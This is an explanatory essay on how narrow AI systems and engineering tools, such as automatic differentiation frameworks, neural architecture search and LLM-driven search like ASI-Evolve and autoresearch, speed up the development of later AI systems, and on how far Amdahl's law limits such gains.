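# How narrow AI and better tools speed up the building of better narrow AI

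## What the idea is and where it comes from

Narrow AI systems and ordinary engineering tools can speed up the development of new AI systems, which can in turn be used in better tools. Kernels are one example. These are small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and training an AI model means running them an enormous number of times. Suppose a company's AI system writes a kernel that runs a fifth faster than the one its engineers wrote. If the company uses that kernel to train the next version of the system on the same chips, it can finish sooner or do more training in the same time. If that version writes better kernels, the training of the version after it can speed up again. None of these programs needs a broad understanding of the world, and engineers, rather than the programs themselves, apply each improvement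 to the next version.

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for one bounded kind of task, such as placing components on a chip or outlining the objects in a photograph. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The line between the two is not sharp, because engineers sometimes build a language model into a tool that has a single job. AI-building infrastructure is everything people use to make and run AI systems: software, chips, data pipelines and tests of model quality. A feedback loop is a cycle in which an improved AI system or tool speeds up the next improvement.

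Many useful improvements never become part of a loop. For example, a team that needs ten months to build each model might adopt a better data-labelling program that cuts this to eight. Every later model then takes eight months too. This permanent gain is valuable, but the team doesn't keep getting faster. The gain feeds back only if the eight-month model helps improve the labelling program, so that the next model takes, say, seven months. Even then, the gains can shrink. If successive models take ten, eight, seven, and six and three-quarter months, each improvement contributes to the next, but the fourth model is finished only about a week faster than the third.

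### Bootstrapping and the ultraintelligent machine

The idea is much older than today's AI. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, put it at the centre of a research plan in 1962. He wanted computers to help people with hard intellectual work, and he proposed to start with computer programmers, partly because the researchers on such a project would be programmers themselves. A group of four to six people would write tools for the kind of programming their own research required, use them at once, and write the next set with their help. This strategy became known as bootstrapping. Engelbart thought people could tell whether it was working without fine measurement, because a group that was making headway would plainly be finishing programs sooner. He advised a group with no obvious gain after a year or so to turn to more scientific methods.

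Computer makers were creating a similar feedback loop at about the same time. By the late 1950s, engineers had begun writing programs to check the logic and plan the wiring of the next computer. Faster computers could run larger design programs, which let engineers design machines too intricate to draw by hand.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a very different account in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), and it is the one most people now associate with AI improving AI. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

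Good's definition is broader than his conclusion requires. To start the cycle, a machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, not at law or poetry. But he put all these abilities into one machine, and later writers often went further and imagined that machine transforming itself.

An idea close to Good's is still in use. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." Anthropic also reports that it is giving AI systems a growing share of its development work, and that this is speeding the work up. So there is a long stretch between AI that plays no part in building AI and AI that does all of it, and Good's argument explains little about what happens there.

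### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had earlier worked on nanotechnology, wrote an account of that stretch. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, begins with the way people actually produce AI systems, which is through research and development, and research and development divides into tasks. The core of his argument has three steps:

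1. As AI advances, people will be able to automate or speed up every kind of human task, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will let people automate or speed up all of AI research and development, a piece at a time.

Drexler offers the first step as a hypothesis, and almost all of the argument depends on it. Someone who doubts that machines will ever choose good research problems can reject the word "all" in the conclusion. A weaker version avoids this objection. If AI can take over some tasks, and some of those belong to AI research, then progress in AI speeds up part of its own production, which is all that a loop built from narrow AI requires. Both versions imply that AI helps speed up its own development, but neither includes a rate, so the process could take five years or a hundred.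 Drexler calls the process "asymptotically" recursive, but that word doesn't settle the rate either. When a listener at his 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked what it meant, he admitted that he was probably abusing the term and said he had in mind a scope and a level of skill that keep rising toward some arbitrary limit.

Drexler's list of AI development tasks covers developing training algorithms, making benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for network designs, and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none requires a system that can do all the others. Specialised tools can therefore take over the tasks one at a time, with people or other software passing the results along. Each tool can be an ordinary product that stays fixed until its makers replace it, yet the whole stock of methods, chips and software improves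 faster. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement, and he stresses that nothing in it corresponds to the "self" in self-improvement.

Drexler thinks that putting the whole process inside one agent that modifies itself would be harder than building separate tools and would bring no compensating advantage. The agent would need every research ability that the separate tools have, which would be no simpler for being combined, and it would have to be tightly integrated and autonomous as well. He also expects central development to produce better systems. The makers of self-driving cars can train a new version on the experience of a whole fleet, test it and send it to every car, whereas a single car that altered its own software could learn only from its own journeys. Finally, a system able to improve itself must already be good at building AI systems, so its developers could use that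 skill in ordinary research before anyone built it into an agent.

These are good reasons to think that a self-modifying agent is unnecessary, but weaker reasons to think that nobody will build one, and Drexler does not claim that nobody will. He writes that the same development tools would make such an agent easier to build, that someone probably will build it unless others prevent it, and that no clear line separates the safe path from the unsafe one. A questioner at the 2018 talk had already raised the commercial worry that a system combining general learning with competence at everything might be more useful.

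Drexler then extends the argument from AI research to intelligence in general. He describes what AI systems do as services, meaning tasks they perform for a person or another program. In his favourite example, a translation system might draw on history, chemistry and human psychology to get a passage right, but still do nothing except translate. He defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new abilities. By that definition, a collection of services that can design, train and test a new service on request has general intelligence, even if no single service does. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and offers it partly as a forecast of AI development and partly as advice. It is a much larger claim than recursive technology improvement, since one can accept that separate tools speed up AI research and still doubt that they will ever add up to general intelligence.

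People keep several jobs in this process. The automated searches Drexler knew of in 2019 worked only within a space of possibilities that a researcher had defined beforehand, and he expected people to keep defining those spaces and inventing the basic methods for some time. At first, automation would help researchers test their own ideas faster. Later, he thought, human work would shift from writing and building toward describing tasks and judging results, and he held that people could supervise from outside the research loop without slowing it.

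The phrase "capability amplification" can cause confusion here because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses it differently. He means using more computation to turn a weaker policy (a rule for choosing actions) into a stronger one. In MIRI's account, he offers as a model the game-playing program AlphaGo, which improves on its first guess by looking ahead through many possible moves.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

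When his 2018 audience asked for concrete cases, Drexler pointed to learning systems that assembled neural networks from standard building blocks better than human designers did. AI was already superhuman at designing a core part of AI, yet he said this was "not revolutionizing the world". He did not dwell on the remark, but it complicates his argument. If a machine can outdo people at a central task of AI research and the field carries on much as before, then the number of tasks machines have taken over is a poor guide to how fast the field is moving.

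Drexler's later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives a partial answer. It describes progress as the removal of friction, the routine labour and expense involved in getting from an idea to a test of it. Some of this friction occurs at bottlenecks that many research projects share, such as coding, preparing data, tracking experiments and managing computing resources, so an improvement at one of them helps people working on quite different problems. One of the essay's examples is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training starts, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. The naive method, grid search, tries every combination on a list. Newer methods use the results so far to pick the next trial, or abandon poor trials early, and they often cut the cost by a factor of ten or more. When trials cost that much less, researchers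 also try things they would not have tried before.

That factor of ten compares the new methods with a crude one, so the saving over a careful researcher's approach is probably smaller. It also applies to only one step. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* asserts that many such gains compound, and notes that the tools are often AI systems that the same research then improves, with people in between. It gives no figure for AI research as a whole, and grants that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change. The loop it describes also includes more than narrow AI, since language models play a large part in understanding requests, reviewing results and operating other tools.

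There is a simple formula for how little one bottleneck can matter. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it applies to any process whose steps follow one another. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the total time that one step takes, s is the factor by which that step becomes faster, and S is the factor by which the whole process becomes faster.

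Suppose a team spends 100 days on a new model: 40 days labelling data, 30 days training it, and 30 days deciding what to try and checking the results. A narrow AI system then makes the labelling ten times faster. The share of the work that speeds up, p, is 0.4, and it speeds up by a factor, s, of 10, so the overall speedup is S = 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. The project takes 64 days instead of 100. It would still take 60 days if the labelling were instantaneous.

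If the new model then helps to make labelling ten times faster again, the second round of the loop saves much less time. Labelling now takes only 4 of the 64 days, so the project gets 3.6 days shorter, or about 6 per cent faster, compared with the 36 days saved in the first round. A set of tools that doubled the speed of every step would have cut the original 100 days to 50, whereas improving labelling alone could never cut them below 60. This is the best argument for Drexler's emphasis on many tools at many points, and also a reason for caution about any single tool.

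Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people with a faster tool often do more work instead of finishing early. The team in the example might still spend its 100 days and label ten times as many images, hoping to get a better model. The law doesn't predict how much better the model will be, so the team would have to measure any gain in quality separately.

Three questions help in assessing a new loop of this kind. The first is what exactly the tool improved, since "ten times faster" means little without knowing which step it refers to. The second is how much the whole process of building AI gained, which depends on that step's share of the time or the cost. The third is whether the gain fed the next round. Answering that takes evidence from at least two rounds, because a better tool closes a loop only when an AI system built with it goes on to improve the tool or another part of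 the infrastructure used to build the next system.

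## Automatic differentiation and shared software: infrastructure that is not itself AI

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large networks have billions of them. A program measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers as a single number, the error. It then calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. The program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

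For decades, researchers commonly worked out gradients by hand. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers introducing a new model would derive formulas for its derivatives, turn them into code and plug the code into a standard optimisation program. This was slow and error-prone, and researchers had to derive new formulas whenever they wanted to try a different model.

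Automatic differentiation computes a model's gradient by splitting the model's calculation into elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, and combining their known derivatives as numbers while the program runs. Two other methods work poorly for large networks. A program can nudge each parameter in turn and rerun the model to see how the error changes, but a model with a million parameters then needs about a million extra runs for every training step. Computer algebra can derive a formula for the gradient, but the formula can grow exponentially longer than the original, and the method copes badly with models that contain loops and branches.

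### A worked example

Take a model with two parameters, w and b, that predicts p = w × x + b. Suppose w is 2 and b is 1, the input x is 3, and the right answer is 10. The error E is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. The calculation has two steps:

p = 2 × 3 + 1 = 7

E = (7 − 10)² = 9

This is the forward pass, and the program keeps the intermediate value, 7. The backward pass starts from the error and returns towards the parameters. The derivative of the square is 2 × (7 − 10) = −6, so a tiny increase in p lowers E by six times as much. A tiny increase in w raises p by three times as much, because x is 3, while an increase in b raises p by the same amount. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along each path:

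dE/dw = −6 × 3 = −18

dE/db = −6 × 1 = −6

Both numbers are negative, so both parameters should go up. If the program moves each by a hundredth of its derivative, w becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The prediction rises to 7.6 and the error falls from 9 to 5.76.

The program needs only a rule for each kind of operation, so nobody has to derive a formula for the whole model. A programmer can write each rule once for every model that will use it. When a variable affects the result by several routes, the program adds up the contributions. Baydin and colleagues use the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The derivative with respect to x₂ is about 1.72, the sum of 2 from the product and about −0.28 from the sine.

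Working backwards, known as reverse mode, saves computation because the paths share their later stages. In the example, the program calculated −6 once and used it for both parameters. With a million parameters, a single backward pass would still produce the whole gradient, whereas working forwards would take a separate pass for each parameter. Each operation in the forward pass adds only a few operations of similar size to the backward pass (a multiplication adds two more multiplications, for instance), so the total number of operations stays within a fixed multiple of the number needed to run the function. Baydin and colleagues say that multiple is below six, and typically two or three.

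Baydin and colleagues timed three methods of computing the derivatives of a formula from physics. With 50 variables, reverse mode took about 2 times as long as the formula alone, forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and nudging the variables took 28.6 times as long. With a single variable, all three took between 1.1 and 1.5 times as long, so reverse mode's advantage comes from the number of variables. Reverse mode needs more memory, however, because the program must keep intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them. Some programs keep only a portion and recalculate the rest. In one case that Baydin and colleagues cite, this cut memory use by up to 95 per cent but increased computing time by 33 per cent.

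### From Theano to JAX

The mathematics of automatic differentiation is much older than the deep-learning boom. In 1980, Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that carried out reverse mode automatically. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues popularized backpropagation, which applies the same procedure to a neural network's error. Yet Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, found that people in machine learning made "scant use" of the available tools. They used backpropagation to find gradients, but often applied it to each new design by hand. A few systems had combined neural networks with automatic differentiation since the late 1980s, but these had not changed the field's habits.

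Researchers at the Université de Montréal began developing Theano in 2008. A user described a model in the programming language Python, and Theano built a graph of its operations, worked out the gradient and compiled everything into fast code. By changing one setting, the user could run the same model on an ordinary processor or on a graphics chip (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Other programmers built simpler tools on top of Theano, including Keras and Lasagne. In *Theano*, Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) counted about 250 contributors to the code and 38,000 downloads in a month. Development ended in 2017, according to *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

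Google released a rival, TensorFlow, as open-source software in November 2015. Its main advantage was scale. In *TensorFlow*, Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) reported that the same model could run with little or no change on a phone or on hundreds of machines. Google's earlier designs for training across many machines had fixed how those machines stored and updated shared parameters. In *TensorFlow*, Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) explain that the new system let developers change this, so they could try new training algorithms without rebuilding the underlying system.

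Theano and TensorFlow both required the user to define the whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch, released in 2017, runs each line as written and records the operations as they happen. Researchers could now print a number halfway through a model, use an ordinary debugger, or write a loop whose length depends on the data. Earlier tools such as Chainer also worked this way, but more slowly. The paper *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) states that losing a tenth of the speed was acceptable for a much simpler tool, but a slowdown of 100 per cent was not. Google researchers released JAX in 2018. It turns an ordinary Python function that calculates an error into one that calculates the gradient, and users can combine this with automatic compilation for different chips.

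The evidence for how much these tools sped up research is testimony. Paszke and colleagues write that automatic differentiation made it "significantly easier to experiment", and *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* credits Theano and its successors with opening neural networks to far more people. Both judgments are plausible, but both come from people with an interest in the conclusion, as toolmakers or as advocates of a theory. The available numbers measure adoption. In 2019, for example, 296 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, mentioned PyTorch, which shows that researchers found it useful but not how much time it saved them.

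One case suggests that the tools did more to spread deep learning than to start it. Alex Krizhevsky's network, which set off the boom by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, ran on GPU code he had written himself, including the backward step for each type of layer. A very capable programmer could manage without a framework, but most of the people who followed him into the field probably could not have, or would have tried fewer ideas.

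Without a record of how much of a project's time went to deriving gradients, Amdahl's law can't give an upper limit on the time that automatic differentiation saves directly. Even that record would leave out the models that researchers would never have attempted if they had to derive the gradients by hand.

### Donoho's "frictionless reproducibility"

Frameworks also made it easier for researchers to build on each other's work. Someone who downloads a PyTorch model and adds a layer doesn't have to work out new derivatives, because the software computes the gradient of the altered model. The Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that this kind of sharing is the main reason machine learning has advanced so quickly.

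Donoho points to three practices that matured together in the 2010s. Researchers share their data, share code that lets others rerun the entire experiment, and compete on defined tasks with a common dataset, a numerical score and a public ranking. He uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for what results when anyone can obtain all of this at once without asking permission. A researcher can then rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, others copy the change and build on it.

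In Donoho's account, the exchange stalls if any of these practices is missing. Teams in the Netflix contest for better film recommendations, which ended in 2009, had common data and a score but did not widely share their code, so outsiders could not build on it. Medical researchers may publish their methods but have to keep patients' records private, so others have no common data for comparing methods. Researchers who share data and code without a contest have no agreed score to improve, so their work attracts less concentrated effort.

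Donoho thinks that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same practices would have made some other method similarly successful. He points out that scored contests in earlier decades had produced large improvements in speech, fingerprint and face recognition with older techniques.

Other fields certainly have obstacles that such practices could remove. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38 per cent of the shared code was unusable and only 31 per cent of the workflows could be reproduced. But this contrast can't show that sharing caused machine learning's fast progress. A computer can score an image classifier, while testing a theory of human memory may require new experiments on people. A field with quick, cheap tests would probably move faster whatever its sharing practices. Fast progress may also encourage sharing,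 because researchers gain more by joining an active contest than a dormant one.

Machine learning also falls short of the ideal. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, reports complaints from computer scientists that much prominent conference work still can't be reproduced. He blames the pressure to present breakthroughs several times a year, which rewards tuning a method to one problem and leaving out the details. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist quoted in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), worries that some of the apparent progress comes from fitting models to the standard tests. She had seen a graph in which models' guaranteed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had hardly improved in seven or eight years.

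### Computing power and money

Gelman lists the usual explanations for progress in this field: new algorithms, large datasets and fast parallel computing. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, but he objects that more computing improves results very little. Accuracy on standard tasks rises so slowly with the size of models and datasets that each further gain costs far more than the last, and in 2023 he doubted that training budgets could grow another hundredfold over the next decade.

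This argument is about value for money, and it leaves open what caused the progress that did occur. If, for illustration, errors fell with the tenth root of computing power, 10,000 times as much computing would cut them by a factor of about 2.5. That would be a poor return on an enormous investment, but it could still account for a large share of the total progress. Donoho grants that scaling up worked in the decade before he wrote.

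Money is a bigger problem for his claim that deep learning was replaceable. He supports it by imagining that society had put equivalent resources into another method, with thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars each for salaries and computing. Because the example changes the method but not the money, it can't show that sharing mattered more than spending, even if he is right about deep learning.

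Protein structure prediction offers a better test. Since 1994 researchers have competed in CASP, a recurring contest to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Donoho says CASP followed all three practices rigorously and improved predictions gradually. Predictions improved markedly when the AI company DeepMind entered with deep learning and, in his words, "overwhelming computational resources". Open exchange was therefore not enough for rapid progress here, but it contributed greatly to DeepMind's success because it gave the company a well-defined problem, public data and a trusted way to tell whether it had succeeded.

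Commercial labs that keep their methods secret can still use everything others publish, so their success does not refute Donoho, though it does weaken his suggestion that progress depends on everyone taking part. The explanations also overlap. Shared frameworks let people who could not program a GPU use the new computing power, and promising results in open contests helped attract the money. Nobody has separated these contributions, and Donoho's ranking of them remains his opinion.

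### People in the loop

PyTorch shows how the feedback loop worked. Researchers built models with the early frameworks, and the models' success brought more people into the field. Some of these newcomers grew tired of debugging calculations they could not inspect and wrote PyTorch, which fixed the problem. Their colleagues used it to build the next models. People carried each improvement forward, although AI models have recently written some of the underlying kernels. A framework can speed up a whole field even though it does not learn and applies the chain rule the same way every time.

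The same infrastructure also lets people automate some of the human work. Once a program has access to a model, its data and its score, it can vary the model, run it and keep whatever scores better. Donoho expected this practice to spread but to bring only small gains, within limits that people set. He wrote that such searches would "painlessly and rapidly mine out the value of each human-supplied idea".

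## Automated search for network designs and training methods

Neural architecture search uses a program to do part of the work of designing a neural network. A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Researchers usually design architectures by trial and error, the sort of routine Donoho expected programs to take over. Architecture search is part of automated machine learning, or AutoML, a wider effort to automate the choices people make when they build a model, including its hyperparameters.

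### Zoph and Le's controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made the method famous. The two Google researchers trained one neural network, called the controller, to design others. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The networks it designed for this test consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to pick out patterns.

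The search space is the set of designs that the controller can produce. For each layer, it chose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That makes 64 combinations per layer, so a network of 15 layers can take about 10²⁷ forms, even before counting the different ways to connect the layers. Zoph and Le tried 12,800 designs, in a repeating cycle:

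1. The controller writes out a design one choice at a time. Each choice is a random draw, with probabilities that depend on the choices before it.
2. A program builds this "child" network and trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 images.
3. The program tests the child on 5,000 other images. The reward is the cube of the child's best accuracy in the last five passes, which stretches the differences between good designs: 90 per cent accuracy earns 0.73 and 95 per cent earns 0.86.
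4. The program adjusts the controller's parameters to make successful designs more likely.

Automatic differentiation can't carry out the fourth step alone, because accuracy does not vary smoothly as the controller switches from one filter size to another. Zoph and Le used a rule called REINFORCE, which needs only the rewards and the controller's own probabilities. For a batch of m designs, it moves the controller's parameters in the direction

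(1/m) × Σₖ (Rₖ − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ)

where Rₖ is the reward of design k, b is a running average of earlier results, and P(aₜ) is the probability that the controller gave to the t-th choice in that design. Suppose b is 0.75. A design that earns 0.80 makes each of its choices a little more likely next time, and a design that earns 0.70 makes its choices less likely. A bad choice inside a good design gains too, so the controller can sort good choices from bad only by averaging over many designs, each of which costs a full training run.

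Zoph and Le's search took a lot of computation. They trained 800 child networks at a time on 800 GPUs, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives the length of the search as 21 to 28 days. The same work would have taken a single GPU 46 to 61 years.

The best design from the search misclassified 4.47 per cent of the test images. Zoph and Le then widened it by hand, adding 40 filters to every layer, and the error fell to 3.65 per cent. DenseNet, a human-designed family of networks, had reached 3.74 per cent in a comparable version and 3.46 per cent with a refinement that Zoph and Le left out. So the search had roughly matched expert designers on small images.

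The search also had a good deal of human help. Zoph and Le decided where the winning network would shrink its image, grouped its layers in threes so that the controller had fewer to describe, and tuned the training settings afterwards. In an earlier experiment, letting the controller also choose how far each filter moves at every step raised the error from 5.50 to 6.01 per cent. The wider space still contained every design in the narrower one, but there was more to search.

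### Weight sharing

Zoph and Le's search used most of its computing power to train candidate networks, then discarded their weights. Pham and colleagues avoided this waste with a method called ENAS, which uses one large network that contains every design in the search space. Each design is a route through the large network, and designs that use the same part share its weights.

The program trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using designs that the controller samples. Then it freezes the weights and updates the controller for about 2,000 steps, which is quick because every sampled design already has weights that work to some extent. The program repeats both steps many times, then samples several designs and trains the best scorer from scratch.

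The figures that Pham and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 show how much this saved:

| Design | GPUs | Search time | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 | 21–28 days | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| Zoph and Le, widened | 800 | 21–28 days | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| ENAS | 1 | under 8 hours | 21.3 million | 4.23% |
| ENAS, widened | 1 | under 8 hours | 38.0 million | 3.87% |
| DenseNet (designed by people) | – | – | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

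ENAS used about one fifty-thousandth of the GPU time of the earlier search. When both networks have about 38 million parameters, the ENAS design is slightly worse. ENAS has the lower error rate in another comparison, 4.23 per cent against 4.47, but its network there has three times as many parameters.

Later searches, including a second version of ENAS, designed a small module and stacked copies of it. With extra training tricks, the best of these networks in Pham and colleagues' comparison reached 2.65 per cent error and ENAS reached 2.89 per cent, while DenseNet reached 2.56 per cent with more than five times as many parameters. These results support the claim that searched networks could be nearly as accurate as the best human designs and much smaller. That is narrower than what Drexler told his audience in 2018, which was that machines already assembled networks better than human designers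 did.

Weight sharing saves time but makes the scores less reliable. Because all the designs use the same weights, the weights suit none of them perfectly, and a design that would do very well with its own weights may look mediocre with shared ones. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, a 2019 analysis, makes this objection and adds that the procedure isn't guaranteed to converge on an answer. Pham and colleagues, whose error was slightly higher than Zoph and Le's, thought their controller was as good. They instead attributed the gap to having fully trained only one finalist, while Zoph and Le could choose among many.

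### The random-search test

A trained controller is useful only if it finds better designs than random search does. Zoph and Le reported that theirs beat random search on a text-prediction task. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random network, which had an error of 5.86 per cent against 4.23 per cent for ENAS. This is a weak test because a random search would try many designs and keep the best.

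In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) drew designs at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. This method did at least as well as ENAS on the field's two usual benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and a collection of news text called Penn Treebank. Combining random draws with weight sharing did better still, and set a record for architecture search on Penn Treebank. These results suggest that ENAS succeeded mainly because of weight sharing and a well-chosen search space, and that its controller contributed little.

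Kaicheng Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, presented in 2020. They found that, on average, leading search methods performed about as well as random choices from the same search spaces. They also found that designs that ranked highly with shared weights often did not rank highly after separate training, which supports the objection to weight sharing.

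Random search does well partly because only a few choices matter much in a typical model, as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes in its review of search methods. Suppose a researcher has nine trials to set two hyperparameters, and only one of them affects accuracy. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the one that matters, while nine random trials test nine.

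The size and quality of the search space matter too. NASBench-101 is a public table of results for about 423,000 small image networks, which lets researchers check how close a search came to the best design in the table. Keeping the best of 2,000 random designs gave an average test accuracy of 93.66 per cent, while the best design in the table had 94.18 per cent. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), which reports these results, presents the gap as a lot of room for a better method to improve. But random sampling still came within about half a percentage point of the best design after trying fewer than one design in 200.

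In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared weight sharing with random search on progressively larger search spaces, using ImageNet and COCO, two collections of full-sized photographs. The results varied from problem to problem, but weight sharing gave substantial gains on some large, realistic tasks. The 2019 criticism therefore applies best to the small benchmarks on which the field had built its reputation.

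### Discoveries that people went on to use

Some searches produced designs that researchers adopted. The best known is probably EfficientNet, from 2019. Researchers at Google used a search to find a small image network, then enlarged it with their own formula, which increased its depth, width and input image size together. The largest version matched or beat the best accuracy on ImageNet with about an eighth of the parameters of the closest competing network.

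Much of that lead disappeared in 2021, when Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google, including Zoph, updated the training method and scaling rules for ResNet, a human design from 2015. ResNet then matched EfficientNet's accuracy on ImageNet while training 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips. When a new design with a modern training recipe is compared with an old design with an old recipe, the gain attributed to the search also includes the gain from better training.

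Primer, a 2021 search at Google, looked for better versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One very simple change it found was to square the output of a standard function inside each layer. Nvidia used this change in its Nemotron-4 language models, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used it in nanochat, a small language model. Their use of it is good evidence that the change is useful, though it doesn't confirm the savings in computing that Google's researchers claimed for the full design.

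Researchers can also search for an optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into changes to a model's parameters. In 2023 a Google team published Lion, an optimiser they found by searching over short programs and then simplified by hand. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. In the earlier worked example, where the derivatives were −18 and −6, Lion's first step would raise w and b equally. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, the usual choice, because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two.

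A later test did not reproduce Lion's reported gains in speed. Jean Kaddour and colleagues trained two kinds of language model within fixed computing budgets for *No Train No Gain* (2023), and found that Lion had no advantage over a well-tuned version of the usual method. Lion still saves memory, because that saving follows from its update rule.

### ASI-Evolve

In the searches described so far, people listed the available parts and a program combined them. A language model can propose a change in ordinary code, which removes the need for a list. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) built such a system and set it to redesign attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In some newer versions, the work grows only in proportion to length, and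 one of these, DeltaNet, was the baseline.

In each round, a language model receives some earlier designs with notes on how they performed, along with relevant entries from a library that Xu and colleagues prepared from 100 research papers. It then writes a complete new program. Other language-model agents check the program for rule violations and fix crashes. After the test, another agent writes up the lessons for later rounds. The system produced 1,350 candidates in 1,773 rounds.

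Testing every candidate at full size would have taken too much compute, so Xu and colleagues first screened them as models of about 20 million parameters. They then tested the promising ones at about 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet, and trained five of those at about 1.3 billion. All five had a higher overall average than DeltaNet's 51.04 per cent, and the best reached 52.01 per cent.

The gains held for the five designs tested in models about four times larger than those in the second stage. The largest published language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as these larger models. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of about 0.8 percentage points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only about 0.3 on six held-out benchmarks, so some of the improvement probably came from fitting the benchmarks used in the search. One of the five also scored below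 Mamba2, another human design, which averaged 51.38.

These scores also do not measure speed, which is the main reason to want attention that needs less computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not write optimised kernels, so its designs may run more slowly in practice than the best human ones.

They also traced where the ideas came from. About half of all designs derived from the library of human papers, and most of the rest from the system's own earlier trials. They classed 10.1 per cent of all designs as novel, but only 6.6 per cent of the 105 successful ones, or about seven designs.

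Xu and colleagues used the same system to look for a better reinforcement-learning algorithm, the method that trains a language model by rewarding good answers. Over 300 rounds, ten candidates beat the standard algorithm on a model with 4 billion parameters. Only three of the ten gave statistically significant improvements in every subject tested on a model with 14 billion parameters. The best candidate raised the score on a set of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 20 to 31.67 per cent, a larger improvement than any of the attention designs produced.

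### Autoresearch and hyperparameter tuning

Karpathy's autoresearch is much simpler. A language-model agent edits the file that trains a version of nanochat with about 50 million parameters, runs it for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text. In fewer than 100 trials, the agent lowered the model's prediction error from about 0.991 to 0.978 bits per byte. Karpathy reported in March 2026 that about 20 of the agent's changes also worked on a larger version of nanochat, still tiny by commercial standards, and that together they cut the time needed to train it to a fixed level of performance by about 11 per cent.

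The agent can change anything in the file, including the network design and the optimiser. But if it only adjusts numbers, it adds little to older tuning programs, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out when introducing its analysis. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the agent directly with older methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They gave the older methods 14 numbers and settings from Karpathy's file to adjust, while the agent could rewrite the code. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time and ran three times.

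One of the older methods, TPE, compares the settings used in good trials with those used in bad ones and proposes new settings that are more typical of the good trials. Another, CMA-ES, samples from a probability distribution centered on promising settings, then shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in. Neither method uses any knowledge of language models.

| Method | Bits per byte (average) |
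|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Centaur: CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

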